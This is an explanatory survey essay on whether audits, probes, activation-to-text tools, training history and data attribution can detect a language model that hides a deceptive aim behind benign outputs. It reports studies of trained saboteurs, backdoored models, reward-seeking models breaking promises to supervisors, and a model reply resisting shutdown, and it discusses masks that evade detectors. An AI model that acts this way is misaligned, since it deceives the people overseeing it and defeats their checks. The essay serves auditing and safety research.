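The comparison suggests that more access helps, but it doesn't isolate what internal evidence contributed, because there were only four teams and the three winners had the training data as well as the weights. Investigators could also learn about the model's aim from its outputs if they knew to have it write the user's side of the conversation. That text contained information about the aim that the assistant's replies did not.

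*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) later tested the methods that Anthropic uses to audit models before release. Treutlein and colleagues trained three models to sabotage the company, but did not train them to hide it. A human investigator working with an automated auditing agent identified all three and raised no alarm about two benign models. The researchers infer that the audit would detect current Claude models if they were openly trying to sabotage Anthropic. Because the saboteurs were not trained to conceal their behavior, the result gives little evidence about the character of a model that never sabotages anything during an audit.

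### Turning activations into text

Probes and persona directions require researchers to decide in advance what to look for, or to interpret a long list of directions afterwards. Some newer methods describe a model's activations in words. In December 2025, Anthropic presented activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about their own activations. An investigator could ask such a model what it represented while processing an earlier passage, without a probe for that topic.

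A simpler method, the Jacobian lens, converts the activations at a middle layer into a list of words. A Jacobian is a table of how much each of a function's outputs changes when each of its inputs changes slightly. The lens averages many of these tables into one for each layer. If a model is asked to name the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, the lens would ideally show "France" at a middle layer, even though the model answers only "Paris".

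Some text positions in the average add mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, reduced this noise by sorting activations into clusters, fitting a separate table to each, and giving little weight to the clusters that produced poor results. Their version more reliably revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, although they present the work as preliminary.

Lindsey says inspecting activations is becoming more urgent because, as models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, researchers who read only outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems. Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on explaining networks completely, but now gives more attention to research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This research includes monitors that inspect a model's activations and investigations of what a model was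 "thinking" when it misbehaved.

Translations of activations into words are hard to check. If a tool describes a model's activations as "pretending to be helpful", researchers need independent evidence that the model is pretending. A fluent description may still be inaccurate, especially since several explanations can fit the same network. Researchers can easily check the tool when the answer has a known intermediate step, such as "France". For hidden aims, they have few clear examples to check against, a problem Smith and colleagues also describe for probes.

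### No test case has a perfect mask

In all these studies, researchers knew which models or replies to count as deceptive or misaligned because they had trained the model that way, had set up the situation, or had seen the behavior in some output.

| Test case | What the researchers had set up | Outputs that differed from a benign model's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Backdoored models | Training to misbehave when the prompt gives the year as 2024 | Code with security flaws |
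| Probes for strategic deception | Instructions or scenarios that encourage deception | False reports, or deliberately poor test results |
| Cooney's trained liars | Training to lie | False answers, and reasoning that showed the real belief |
| Misaligned versions of GPT-4o | Training on wrong answers | Malicious answers on other subjects |
| Hidden-objective audit | Training to exploit supposed flaws in reward models | Chocolate in unsuitable recipes |
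| Saboteur audit | Training to sabotage Anthropic | Open sabotage |

The same is true of Liars' Bench, a collection of labeled replies that researchers use to compare lie detectors. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) explains that one of its labels counts a reply as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to something it otherwise gets right. The label depends on a difference between two outputs, which a perfect mask does not produce.

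Detectors might still generalize from imperfect masks to perfect ones. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, and say only that nobody can currently test it. Such generalization is most plausible for a deceptive model that consults its hidden aim to produce each benign reply, since much of that process might be the same whether or not the model ever defects. It is less plausible if the aim stays inactive until an opportunity comes, as the 2023 prompts showed with the backdoored model.

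Researchers would find it difficult to build a test case in which a model's hidden aim never shows in its outputs. They could give a model a hidden aim, confirm the aim from its outputs, and then train away every visible sign of it. Afterward, the model might still have the aim and conceal it, or might have lost it. The outputs would be the same either way, so the researchers would no longer know which answer a detector should give.

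Smith and colleagues suggest a partial solution: implanting beliefs that affect more than a model's statements about them. In one existing example, a model has learned to treat the user as being of a particular gender without revealing this. Its other answers still depend on the user's supposed gender, so researchers can confirm that the belief is there. But they can do so only because the belief affects the outputs, which means the model does not mask it perfectly.

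## Training history and data attribution as evidence

A perfect mask may leave no recognizable trace inside a network, but researchers can also examine how the network was trained. Knowing the training procedure can change the starting odds P(M) / P(B) before anyone inspects the network, while data attribution starts from a finished network and one of its outputs.

### Which character would training produce?

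Evan Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) uses a comparison by Ajeya Cotra, in which a child inherits a business and has to hire someone to run it. A saint who wants to help and a schemer who wants control of the company for other purposes both do well in the interview. Similarly, a model that behaves well only to get through training scores as highly as a sincere one. Which one training produces depends on its inductive biases, its tendencies to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. For example, if all the training shapes of one kind are blue and all those of another are red, a network could sort them by shape or by color. According to Hubinger, networks consistently sort by color.

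One argument for expecting deception is based on simplicity. Suppose each extra bit in a network's shortest description halves the chance that training produces that network. A network 10 bits simpler than another is then 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely. *distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment*, a summary of views like Hubinger's, holds that deceptive models are simpler than aligned ones because almost any long-term aim gives a model a motive to behave well during training. A deceptive model can therefore have a very simple aim, while an aligned model needs the particular aim its developers intended.

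But a deceptive model also has to know what the developers want, or it couldn't pretend to want the same thing. Both models therefore have to store that knowledge, which takes, say, 10,000 bits. Beyond that, the benign model needs only a short instruction to pursue what the developers want, while the deceptive model needs an aim of its own and a way to work out that pretending serves that aim. Either model might need a few bits more than the other. The deceptive model would probably also need more computation for each reply, so a bias toward fast networks would favor the benign model. According to the summary, this is correct, but developers probably couldn't rely on such a bias, because limiting computation would also make models less capable.

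There is some evidence that training reaches simple solutions first. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) predicts that agents move from simple strategies that perform poorly to complex ones that perform better. It confirms this in a small grid world, but the result doesn't show which of two characters is simpler.

Another argument is that only a few of the aims a model could have are what its developers wanted, while many others would give it a reason to pretend to have those aims. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed this argument in a 2023 report on such pretense, known as "scheming". He estimated the chance of scheming at about 25% for sufficiently sophisticated, goal-directed models trained by standard methods. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in 2024 that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks almost never work on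 new data, since far more functions fit only the training data than fit both the training data and new data. Networks often do work on new data, so counting each possibility equally must be wrong.

Counting the possible aims can lead to the wrong conclusion if training reaches some aims more often than others. Suppose 999 deceptive aims and one benign aim all lead to the same outputs. Counting them equally gives odds of 999 to 1 for deception. But if training reached the benign aim 10,000 times as often as each deceptive one, the odds would be 999 to 10,000, or about 1 to 10. The count is useful only with an estimate of how often training reaches each aim, and nobody has a reliable one.

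### Does the path matter?

If chance events early in training can lead to very different networks, knowing which solution is simplest isn't enough to predict what training will produce. Hubinger calls this sensitivity to chance high path dependence, and cites copies of BERT that scored alike on familiar kinds of examples but very differently on new ones. As evidence for low path dependence, Hubinger cites networks that memorized answers before learning modular addition, and the finding by Mingard and colleagues that gradient descent produces particular functions about as often as drawing weights at random and keeping those that fit the data. Hubinger leaned slightly toward low path dependence. The addition example is weaker support than it looks, because it concerns the networks' answers, and networks that all add correctly can still use different methods.

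When the path of training matters, so does the order in which a model acquires its properties. David Wheaton's *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* lists four properties that a model would need to become deceptive, including goal-directed behavior. Wheaton argues that a pretrained model already has a good idea of what people want, so training can direct the model toward that before it has both long-term goals and an understanding of its own training. Hubinger argues that once a model understands its training, becoming deceptive quickly improves its score. Developers could in principle check these predictions about the order of events by saving copies of a model throughout training.

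Ziqian Zhong's *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (2026) gives an example of path dependence. A model with 2 billion weights was trained using its own 0-to-9 ratings of its answers as rewards. All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, and each used one of two ways of asking for the rating, but the resulting personas differed widely. Some claimed humanlike feelings, one called itself the Guardian Angel of China, and another praised its own answers as a "full Band 10/10". Zhong calls it a toy project. Ordinary training is probably less erratic, because a model that sets its own rewards can amplify small accidents that an outside grader would correct.

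The result of training also depends on the model's starting point. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which this process amplifies tendencies the model already has. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied more than 100 sequences of training tasks and tested the resulting agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments. Large comparisons like this could eventually replace some of the guesswork about inductive biases, at least for aims that show in behavior.

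### Reward-seeking during one training run

A model can score well because it does what its developers want or because it does whatever it believes the grader rewards. The two cases are indistinguishable as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguished them by changing what models believed.

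Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI made two copies of a model. They trained one on invented documents implying that the grader rewards completing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The documents for the other copy reversed the two preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. A model that acts only on its developers' wishes should do what the leadership prefers in both cases, while a model that seeks reward should do what the grader prefers.

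They did this with checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

| Saved copy of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward task completion | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late copy was much more sensitive to its beliefs about the grader. Across 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader also rose on average, while preferences between other authorities changed little. In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat for reward raised its average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

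The researchers implanted the beliefs through training because a capable model may recognize that it is being tested if a prompt states a grader's preference. The two copies start out identical, so the gap between them comes from what the documents imply. This avoids the problem with network A, where different weights alone can cause different responses to training.

The trend may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not replicate the effect. Reward-seeking is also broader than deception. A model might seek the grader's approval for its own sake or to protect some other aim, and Højmark and colleagues' measure doesn't distinguish between the two.

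### How unrewarded traits spread

Training can make a trait more common even if the grader never looks for it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let s be a score for how strongly a reply shows a trait, and T the average score over the model's replies. Let ω be a reply's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. If Δs is any change in the score that a given reply receives, then:

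ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω × Δs]

The first term is the covariance, which is positive if training makes replies with the trait more probable. The formula follows from the definitions, since the new average is E[ω × (s + Δs)], the old one is E[s], and E[ω] is 1 because probabilities still add up to 1. Suppose 20% of replies are flattering, and one step multiplies their probabilities by 1.2 and those of all other replies by 0.95. The flattering share rises to 24%. The covariance equals this increase, since E[ω × s] − E[ω] × E[s] = 0.24 − 0.20 = 0.04.

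Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a model with half a billion weights that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each training question came with a hint from the user, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When at least half of the hints were right, the model followed almost every wrong hint in later tests. Agreeing with the user had correlated with answering correctly during training, so it became more common. The equation closely tracked this change.

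If a trait can be read off a reply, Δs is zero and only the covariance remains. If no reply shows the trait, the covariance is zero too. Rewards therefore can't spread a perfectly masked character by selecting its deceptive replies, because it produces none. If researchers measure the trait from activations, Δs need not be zero, so the second term can change the average even when every reply keeps the same probability and ω is always 1. A hidden aim could in principle grow or fade without any visible change, as a side effect of other changes that training makes to the weights.

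Reward-seeking may spread because it is useful in many settings. A model could learn a separate skill for each of 100 tasks, or learn once to work out what graders reward. *Physics of RL* compares these possibilities in a mathematical toy model where practice on one task partly transfers to others. In the toy model, adding more varied tasks favors reward-seeking reasoning if it gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as the separate skills. The post calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including that getting better at a task directly doesn't help a model that reasons about reward. A commenter objects that the toy model doesn't account for how hard each skill is to learn.

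Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, expresses such arguments in measurable quantities. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, breaks a change in how common a trait is into the training pressures behind it. The researchers checked the framework on several training procedures and models. It too predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments. If so, the variety of a model's training tasks is relevant to the starting odds, although it affects the odds of reward-seeking much more directly than those of a perfect mask.

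### The same outputs with a different past

Two networks can give nearly the same outputs and still retain traces of different training histories. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) showed this with language models of 100 million parameters. The reference model was trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and the oracle model was trained only on the English.

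In one experiment, researchers took a reference model that had learned Korean and trained it to imitate the probabilities of an oracle model that hadn't. They used both English and Korean text and continued until the KL divergence was close to zero. They trained a third network, starting from random weights, to imitate the oracle in the same way. All three now behaved almost identically, as if none had ever learned Korean. When the researchers trained each on Korean for 500 steps, the reference model relearned it much faster than the other two, which learned at about the same speed. The same happened with models that had or hadn't learned multiplication and division.

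Here, training history predicted something that the matched outputs did not show. This suggests that a model whose developers trained away a visible deceptive character deserves more suspicion than a model that never had one, even if the two now answer alike. The analogy is limited because Lee and colleagues studied abilities, and an ability that a network can quickly regain is not the same as a hidden aim. The outputs also matched very closely rather than exactly.

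The random network's slow relearning suggests a remedy. Lee and colleagues applied standard methods for suppressing an ability, then trained a fresh network to imitate the result. The fresh network did not acquire most of the suppressed ability. A variant that uses less computation only partly randomizes the old weights before the imitation. At its strongest setting, it produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the computation and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. Imitation in a fresh network might similarly fail to transfer a hidden aim that never affects the outputs, but only if the outputs contain no trace of the aim.

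### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model's outputs can carry traits that no reader would notice. In one experiment in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues prompted a "teacher" model to love owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything but numbers and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student was a copy of the same base model without the prompt, and it often came to prefer owls too.

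Cloud and colleagues explained this with a theorem about models that share their starting weights. Let θ₀ be those weights, and δ the small change that gave the teacher its trait. Let J be the table of how much each output on the training inputs changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ. If the student takes one gradient step of size η to reduce half the squared difference, its weights change by Δ = ηJᵀJδ. Multiplying by δ gives:

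δᵀΔ = η × ‖Jδ‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the inputs are about. Suppose the teacher and student both start with two weights, each equal to 1. A model's number output is the sum of its weights, and its preference for owls is the first weight. The teacher's first weight rises to 1.2, which raises its number output from 2 to 2.2. To match 2.2, gradient descent raises both of the student's weights to 1.1, so the student's preference for owls rises by half as much as the teacher's did. If the preference depended instead on a third weight with no effect on the number output, the same training would not change the student's preference.

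Later experiments broadly support the importance of a shared start but show that it isn't strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used versions of Pythia with 160 million weights. They counted the students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did. The control students had learned from numbers generated by an unbiased teacher.

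| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting weights and order of pretraining data | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of data only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Abilities can also pass from a teacher model to a student. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a teacher to count letters, then trained students on its answers to ordinary instructions. The students' letter-counting accuracy rose to as much as 59.8%, while a control student stayed at 26.6%. A student built on a different base model scored 9.5%, close to its control's 9.3%.

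Researchers disagree about when the effect occurs. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attributed it to low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers often train instead of the full model. In their experiments, the effect was strongest for adapters of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained every weight. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, say the peak at intermediate sizes came from not adjusting the learning rate to the adapter's size. When they corrected this, the effect was strongest for the smallest adapters. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher model that favored cats, a student with the smallest adapter named the cat as its favorite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with every weight trained. But Tang and colleagues found transfer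 when training every weight, as did *Subliminal Steering* (2026), so the effect doesn't require adapters.

How strongly the trait appears can also depend on the prompt. Nief and colleagues trained student models on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, using a standard opening instruction that named the model Qwen. The best student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the same instruction and 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% before training. A tester who left out the instruction would have seen little of the change.

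A full record of a model's history should therefore include which models wrote its training data and what those models were built from. Filtering the text for signs of a trait may not be enough. But in these experiments the trait showed in the students' answers, and nobody has shown that a trait can be passed on this way without showing in the answers at all.

### Estimating one example's influence

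The direct way to find out how a training example affected an output is to retrain the model without it. Doing this for each of billions of examples would take far too much computation, so researchers estimate the result with influence functions, a method from statistics.

Let θ be the list of all the network's weights, and let L(z, θ) be the loss on training example z, which is a measure of how badly the network predicts it. Training on N examples ideally finds the weights that minimize the average loss, R(θ). At that minimum, the gradient ∇R(θ), the list of slopes with respect to each weight, is zero. Now give example z a little extra weight ε. The best weights shift by some small amount d, so that the slopes of the new total are zero:

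∇R(θ + d) + ε∇L(z, θ + d) = 0

Let H be the Hessian of R, the table of second derivatives that describes how the slopes change as the weights change. Since ∇R(θ) = 0, ∇R(θ + d) is approximately Hd for a small shift d. Ignoring terms smaller than ε gives Hd + ε∇L(z, θ) = 0, so d = −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ), where H⁻¹ is the inverse of H.

Finally, let f(θ) be the output of interest, such as the log-probability of a particular reply. It changes by about ∇f(θ)ᵀd, where ᵀ means that one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products. Dividing by ε gives the influence of z on f:

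−∇f(θ)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(z, θ)

A positive value means that more weight on the example would raise f. Removing the example corresponds to ε = −1/N.

For example, suppose a model with one weight, θ, learns from the numbers 2, 4 and 9 by minimizing the average of ½(θ − z)², so θ settles on their mean, 5. H is 1, the slope of the loss on 9 is 5 − 9 = −4, and f is θ itself, so the influence of the 9 is 4. The formula predicts that removing the 9 lowers θ by 4/3, to about 3.67, but the mean of 2 and 4 is 3. The estimate is poor because the 9 was a third of the data. With thousands of examples, the error would be tiny. Large networks have other errors because the loss isn't a simple curve and training usually stops before it reaches a minimum.

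### When the answer depends on the choice of weights

Rescaling a unit changes the weights but not the function, which creates a problem for influence functions that use the inverse of the Hessian, H. Suppose a network computes a × ReLU(b × x) and learns from examples with x = 1 and targets that average 1. With the loss ½(ab − y)² for target y, every positive pair with ab = 1 minimizes the average loss. At any such pair, the rows of H are (b², ab) and (ab, a²), so if a and b are both 1, the rows are (1, 1) and (1, 1). H is singular, meaning it has no inverse, because raising a and lowering b to match doesn't change the loss, so the loss has no curvature in that direction. Every continuous symmetry has this effect at a minimum, but swapping two units doesn't, since it jumps to a distant setting of the weights.

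Researchers usually deal with this by damping, which means adding a small positive number λ to each diagonal entry of H. The result always has an inverse at a minimum. For a new example with x = 1 and target 2, the estimated influence on the network's output is then:

(a² + b²) / (a² + b² + λ)

The correct value is 1. With λ = 1, the formula gives 0.67 if a and b are both 1, but 0.99 if a is 10 and b is 0.1. Two networks that compute the same function therefore get different estimates for the same example. In a network with many units, rescaling one unit would raise the estimates for examples that act through it relative to others, which could change the ranking of examples. Renumbering units or rotating coordinates does not change the estimates, because damping is the same in all directions.

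A smaller λ brings both estimates closer to 1. But large networks have many directions with almost no curvature, and dividing by a tiny number in those directions can magnify errors until they dominate the result.

An estimate of how a network would respond to further training should depend on its weights, because the two versions of network A respond differently. The dependence is a flaw when the question is where an answer came from, because rescaling a finished network without changing its outputs doesn't change which examples shaped it. If an auditor's claim about an answer's origin changes after such a rescaling, the claim partly reflects the attribution method.

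### From influence functions to newer methods

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied the method to language models with up to 52 billion weights. They approximated H by treating layers separately and breaking each layer's part of H into smaller matrices. They interpreted damping as a penalty on moving away from the trained weights, so their estimates are closer to the effect of modestly adjusting the finished model than to the effect of training a new one.

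One of the outputs the researchers traced was an assistant's reply that it did not want to be shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential training texts mostly shared phrases with the reply, such as "continue existing". For the largest model, the most influential texts shared themes with it, such as survival and humanlike emotions in machines. This was early evidence that larger models draw on training texts more abstractly, but the abstraction was limited. Influence often fell to almost nothing when the researchers reversed the order of key phrases.

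Researchers test such methods by retraining a small model many times on random parts of its data and checking how well a method's predictions rank the actual results. A rank correlation of 1 means perfect agreement. Ilyas and Engstrom's *MAGIC* (2025) reports that earlier methods often correlated only weakly with the actual results for large networks. Its own method works backward through every step of the training run to calculate how a slight change in each example's weight would have altered the final output. Its predictions came close to the best possible. The method needs no inverse of H, and relabeling the finished network doesn't affect the answer. However, it requires reproducing the whole run with the same random choices and repeating the backward calculation for each output, which would be extremely expensive for a commercial model.

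Kreer and colleagues (2025) avoid inverting H in a different way in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*. They sample many weight settings near the trained one and measure whether the loss on an example and the output of interest rise and fall together. This works even when H is singular. But they penalize distance from the trained weights to keep the samples nearby, so the result again depends partly on the choice of weights.

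Logit-linear selection, a 2026 method by Aden-Ali and colleagues, starts with a trait and searches existing data for examples that would teach it. Each example consists of a prompt, a preferred reply and a rejected one. Feng and colleagues explain that an example's score is how much an instruction such as "You love owls" increases a model's log-probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. If the preferred and rejected replies have log-probabilities of −5 and −4 without the instruction and −4.5 and −4.2 with it, the gap goes from −1 to −0.3, and the score is 0.7. Training on the highest-scoring examples can pass on the trait even though no model wrote them for that purpose. This training tests a prediction about the whole set, which matters if no single example has much effect.

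Subliminal learning may be a case of that kind. Tang and colleagues replaced a biased teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same frequencies but no connection to the prompt or to each other. This preserved 40–92% of the transfer in three Pythia models, but only 5–36% in OLMo models. When frequencies carry most of the signal, it is spread over thousands of lists. An auditor who traced the student's preference for owls might get a long list of numbers, each with a tiny influence and no visible connection to owls.

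### Helpful answers traced to stories about deceivers

A training text's influence is how much it changes the probability of certain words in a model's output. Even if a perfectly accurate method showed that a model's helpful answers depended mostly on stories about machines that pretend to be helpful, this wouldn't establish that the model had learned to pretend, because such stories contain a lot of helpful dialogue. If a fictional robot explains how to repair a boiler before betraying its owner, that explanation can also make a sincere assistant's explanation more probable.

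A benign character could also learn from the betrayal, because a story that shows why people trusted the robot and how the lie hurt them contains information about what honest help involves. An honest assistant also needs to understand deception, so it might have learned about fraud from the same texts as a swindler, just as people learn from such stories without becoming villains.

Auditors could check which part of the story produced the effect. The loss on a text is a sum over its tokens, so they can divide the text's influence among its tokens. If the effect came from the explanation of the boiler, the robot's motive would be irrelevant. An effect from the passage that reveals the motive would be more worrying, but the model might still have learned from that passage how helpful machines are expected to sound.

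It may be more useful to trace the model's internal activations to training data than to trace its answer. This is possible because f can be any smooth function of the weights, including a probe's reading of an activation while the model writes a benign reply. An auditor who had already found a suspicious direction could look for the texts that strengthened it. The invented documents in the hidden-objective audit were a clearer clue because they described the flaws that the model exploited.

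The opposite finding, that a model's helpful answers depend mostly on examples of sincere help, wouldn't clear the model of deception either. One would expect this result from a benign character, but also from a deceptive one that had learned to imitate sincere help, since those examples are the best place to learn it.

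## What it takes for such evidence to favor one character

A sincere character and a deceptive one could learn to be helpful from the same examples, so tracing a model's answers to those examples doesn't favor either. A finding favors one character only if it is more probable under that hypothesis than under the other, and someone has to give a reason for thinking so. The full argument has four premises:

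1. The benign hypothesis, B, and the masked hypothesis, M, agree on every output in a stated set of inputs.
2. They disagree about some other fact, F, which concerns the network's internals or its history.
3. Investigators can find out whether F is true.
4. A linking premise connects F with character, and the reasons for believing it don't come from the outputs on which B and M agree.

For example, F might be that the network keeps estimating whether it could betray the user without being caught while it writes harmless replies. The linking premise would be that deceptive characters are much more likely than benign ones to make such estimates. If all four premises hold and investigators find that F is true, the odds of M go up.

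The fourth premise excludes the shared outputs because they are equally probable under both hypotheses. An auditor who dismisses a suspicious activation because every reply was harmless is reusing evidence that doesn't favor either hypothesis.

The strength of the first premise depends on the set of inputs it covers. Worrall (2009), in *Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence*, distinguishes theories that fit the same data so far from theories that share every observable consequence. If B and M agree only on the tests so far, a new test might distinguish them with less effort than any inspection.

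Magnus (2003), in *Underdetermination and the Claims of Science*, points out that whether evidence can decide between theories also depends on the standard for deciding responsibly. A developer might want odds of 10,000 to 1 against deception before letting a model run a power grid, but accept 100 to 1 for a model that suggests recipes. The same evidence could then be enough for the recipe model but not for the power grid model.

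### Same predictions, different support

Two hypotheses that make the same predictions today may make different ones later, so evidence could still favor one of them. The philosophers Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued this about scientific theories in 1991. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains, they began by pointing out that new instruments change what scientists can observe, and that the further assumptions theories need to yield predictions change too. B and M predict the same text, but they may predict different activations once researchers can record activations and have some idea of what imitation requires.

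Laudan and Leplin also argued that evidence can support one theory more than another even if both have the same observable consequences. Singh (2022), in *Empirical Equivalence & Underdetermination*, describes their example from geology. Continental drift implies that every region's climate has changed, and that magnetic rocks from different periods in the same region line up differently with the Earth's magnetic pole. Measurements of the rocks support continental drift and therefore the claim about climate, although that claim on its own implies nothing about magnetism.

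Evidence from other models could support B in the same way. Suppose a theory holds that a certain training procedure almost always produces sincere assistants, and that many models trained with it have behaved well even in situations where a deceiver would have given itself away. Those results support the theory, and the theory supports B for a new model trained the same way. The argument depends on such situations, because the results would have been the same if the procedure always produced deceivers that behaved exactly like sincere assistants.

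A theory can also have true consequences that don't support it. If regular scripture reading caused puberty, a thousand boys who read scripture from age 7 to 16 would reach puberty. But they would reach it anyway, so nobody would count this in favor of the theory. Similarly, M predicts that a model will give benign answers, but such answers are no reason to believe M.

The philosopher André Kukla defended the opposing view, that every theory has rivals with the same observable consequences. *Underdetermination in Science* describes two of Kukla's recipes for producing such rivals. The first, which Kukla credits to Bas van Fraassen, turns any theory T into the rival theory that T's observable consequences are all true but T itself is false. The second produces the theory that T holds whenever someone is observing and a different theory holds the rest of the time. A character that gives every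 reply a benign character would give, without being benign, fits the first recipe, and one that behaves well only while testers are watching fits the second.

Laudan and Leplin objected that such rivals are parasitic, because all their predictions come from the original theory, and superfluous, because what they add has no observable consequences. M is parasitic, since predicting what a masked character will write means working out what a benign one would write. Kukla replied that legitimate theories can have the same faults. Some have parts with no observable consequences, and scientists who know a theory's explanation is wrong may still want to use its predictions, in which case they believe exactly what the first recipe produces.

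Kukla also pointed out that after any new evidence, one can construct further rivals that fit it too. If a detector finds nothing, a defender of M can propose a mask that the detector can't detect. But the detector's silence still makes M less probable. Suppose M starts at 1%, with 0.8 percentage points on masks that trigger the detector 90% of the time and 0.2 on masks that trigger it only 5% of the time, the same rate as benign characters. If the detector stays silent, the probability of M falls to about 0.3%. More detectors with the same blind spot could lower it to about 0.2%, but no further.

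The philosopher Kyle Stanford compares Kukla's rival theories to Descartes's evil demon, which could deceive anyone about anything and is therefore no special problem for science. The comparison seems right for a masked character that no test, recording or training record could reveal. But it doesn't justify dismissing imperfect masks, because researchers have built models with hidden triggers and hidden aims.

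Acuña and Dieks (2013), in *Another Look at Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination of Theory Choice*, accept most of Laudan and Leplin's reasoning but think it shows only that scientists have tools that may break a tie between theories. They apply this reasoning to Lorentz's ether theory and Einstein's special relativity, which make the same predictions, and conclude that such ties are ordinary scientific problems. If so, no general argument will show whether internal evidence can separate B from M, because the answer will depend on the networks.

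John Norton, another philosopher of science, has a different worry about recipes like Kukla's. If a recipe can produce a rival with the same observable consequences in a few lines, the rival may be the original theory in different words. Some theories of mind imply that this is true of B and M.

### Whether there is a difference to find

Schwitzgebel's *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* defines a superficialist about belief as someone who thinks an entity's beliefs depend only on readily observed facts, such as how it acts and would act. One such view is the interpretationism of Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, on which an entity has a belief if attributing that belief is the right way to interpret its behavior in its environment. It follows that something made of solid balsa wood would believe that plaid dungarees are hideous if it always acted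 and reacted exactly like a person who believes this.

Schwitzgebel's own view, dispositionalism, compares beliefs to personality traits. To be an extravert is to be disposed to act, think and feel as extraverts do, regardless of the brain or history that produced those dispositions. *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (2012) extends the account to desires, intentions and trust. Honesty would presumably work the same way.

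Schwitzgebel defends the view partly by asking why people care about beliefs. Suppose your friend Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous. Jordan acts, thinks and feels just as Trina does but has a very different internal structure, so a strict philosopher says Jordan only "schmelieves" it. You would still want a word for what they have in common, since you could use it to work out which birthday presents to avoid. That word would be more useful than "believe" in the strict sense, and Schwitzgebel suspects people meant the shared state by "believe" all along.

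If this is right, the second premise fails when B and M agree on every possible input, just as it would if character consisted of Chalmers's quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. The premise still holds if they agree only on the tests run so far.

A dispositionalist might also find a difference in conscious experience, which Schwitzgebel counts among the relevant dispositions. A person who says one thing while inwardly thinking the opposite is not a clear case of someone who believes what they say. A masked model could differ from a benign one in this way only if it had experiences, and Schwitzgebel expects disagreement about AI consciousness to last a long time. For practical purposes, he proposes the term "belief\*", which depends on behavior and leaves experience out.

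A disposition can exist without ever showing. A glass packed in foam, for example, is fragile even if it never breaks. Similarly, one could say that a network is disposed to defect if a high enough value of one activation would make it do so, even though no input ever produces that value. But removing the foam doesn't change the glass, while setting the activation by hand interferes with the network, so it isn't clear whether this reveals a disposition or creates one.

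Dispositional views apply more easily to language models now than they did a few years ago. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses a simulated character, run by a language model, whose initial description gave it the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. Little else connects the character's many conversations that day or explains why a party gradually took shape. But in March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then listed the elements and concluded that the answer was cobalt. Schwitzgebel doubted that a model so inconsistent had a belief\* on the matter. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that highly capable models are now coherent enough that attributing beliefs to them predicts their behavior well, though it leaves open whether they really have beliefs.

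### The case for looking inside

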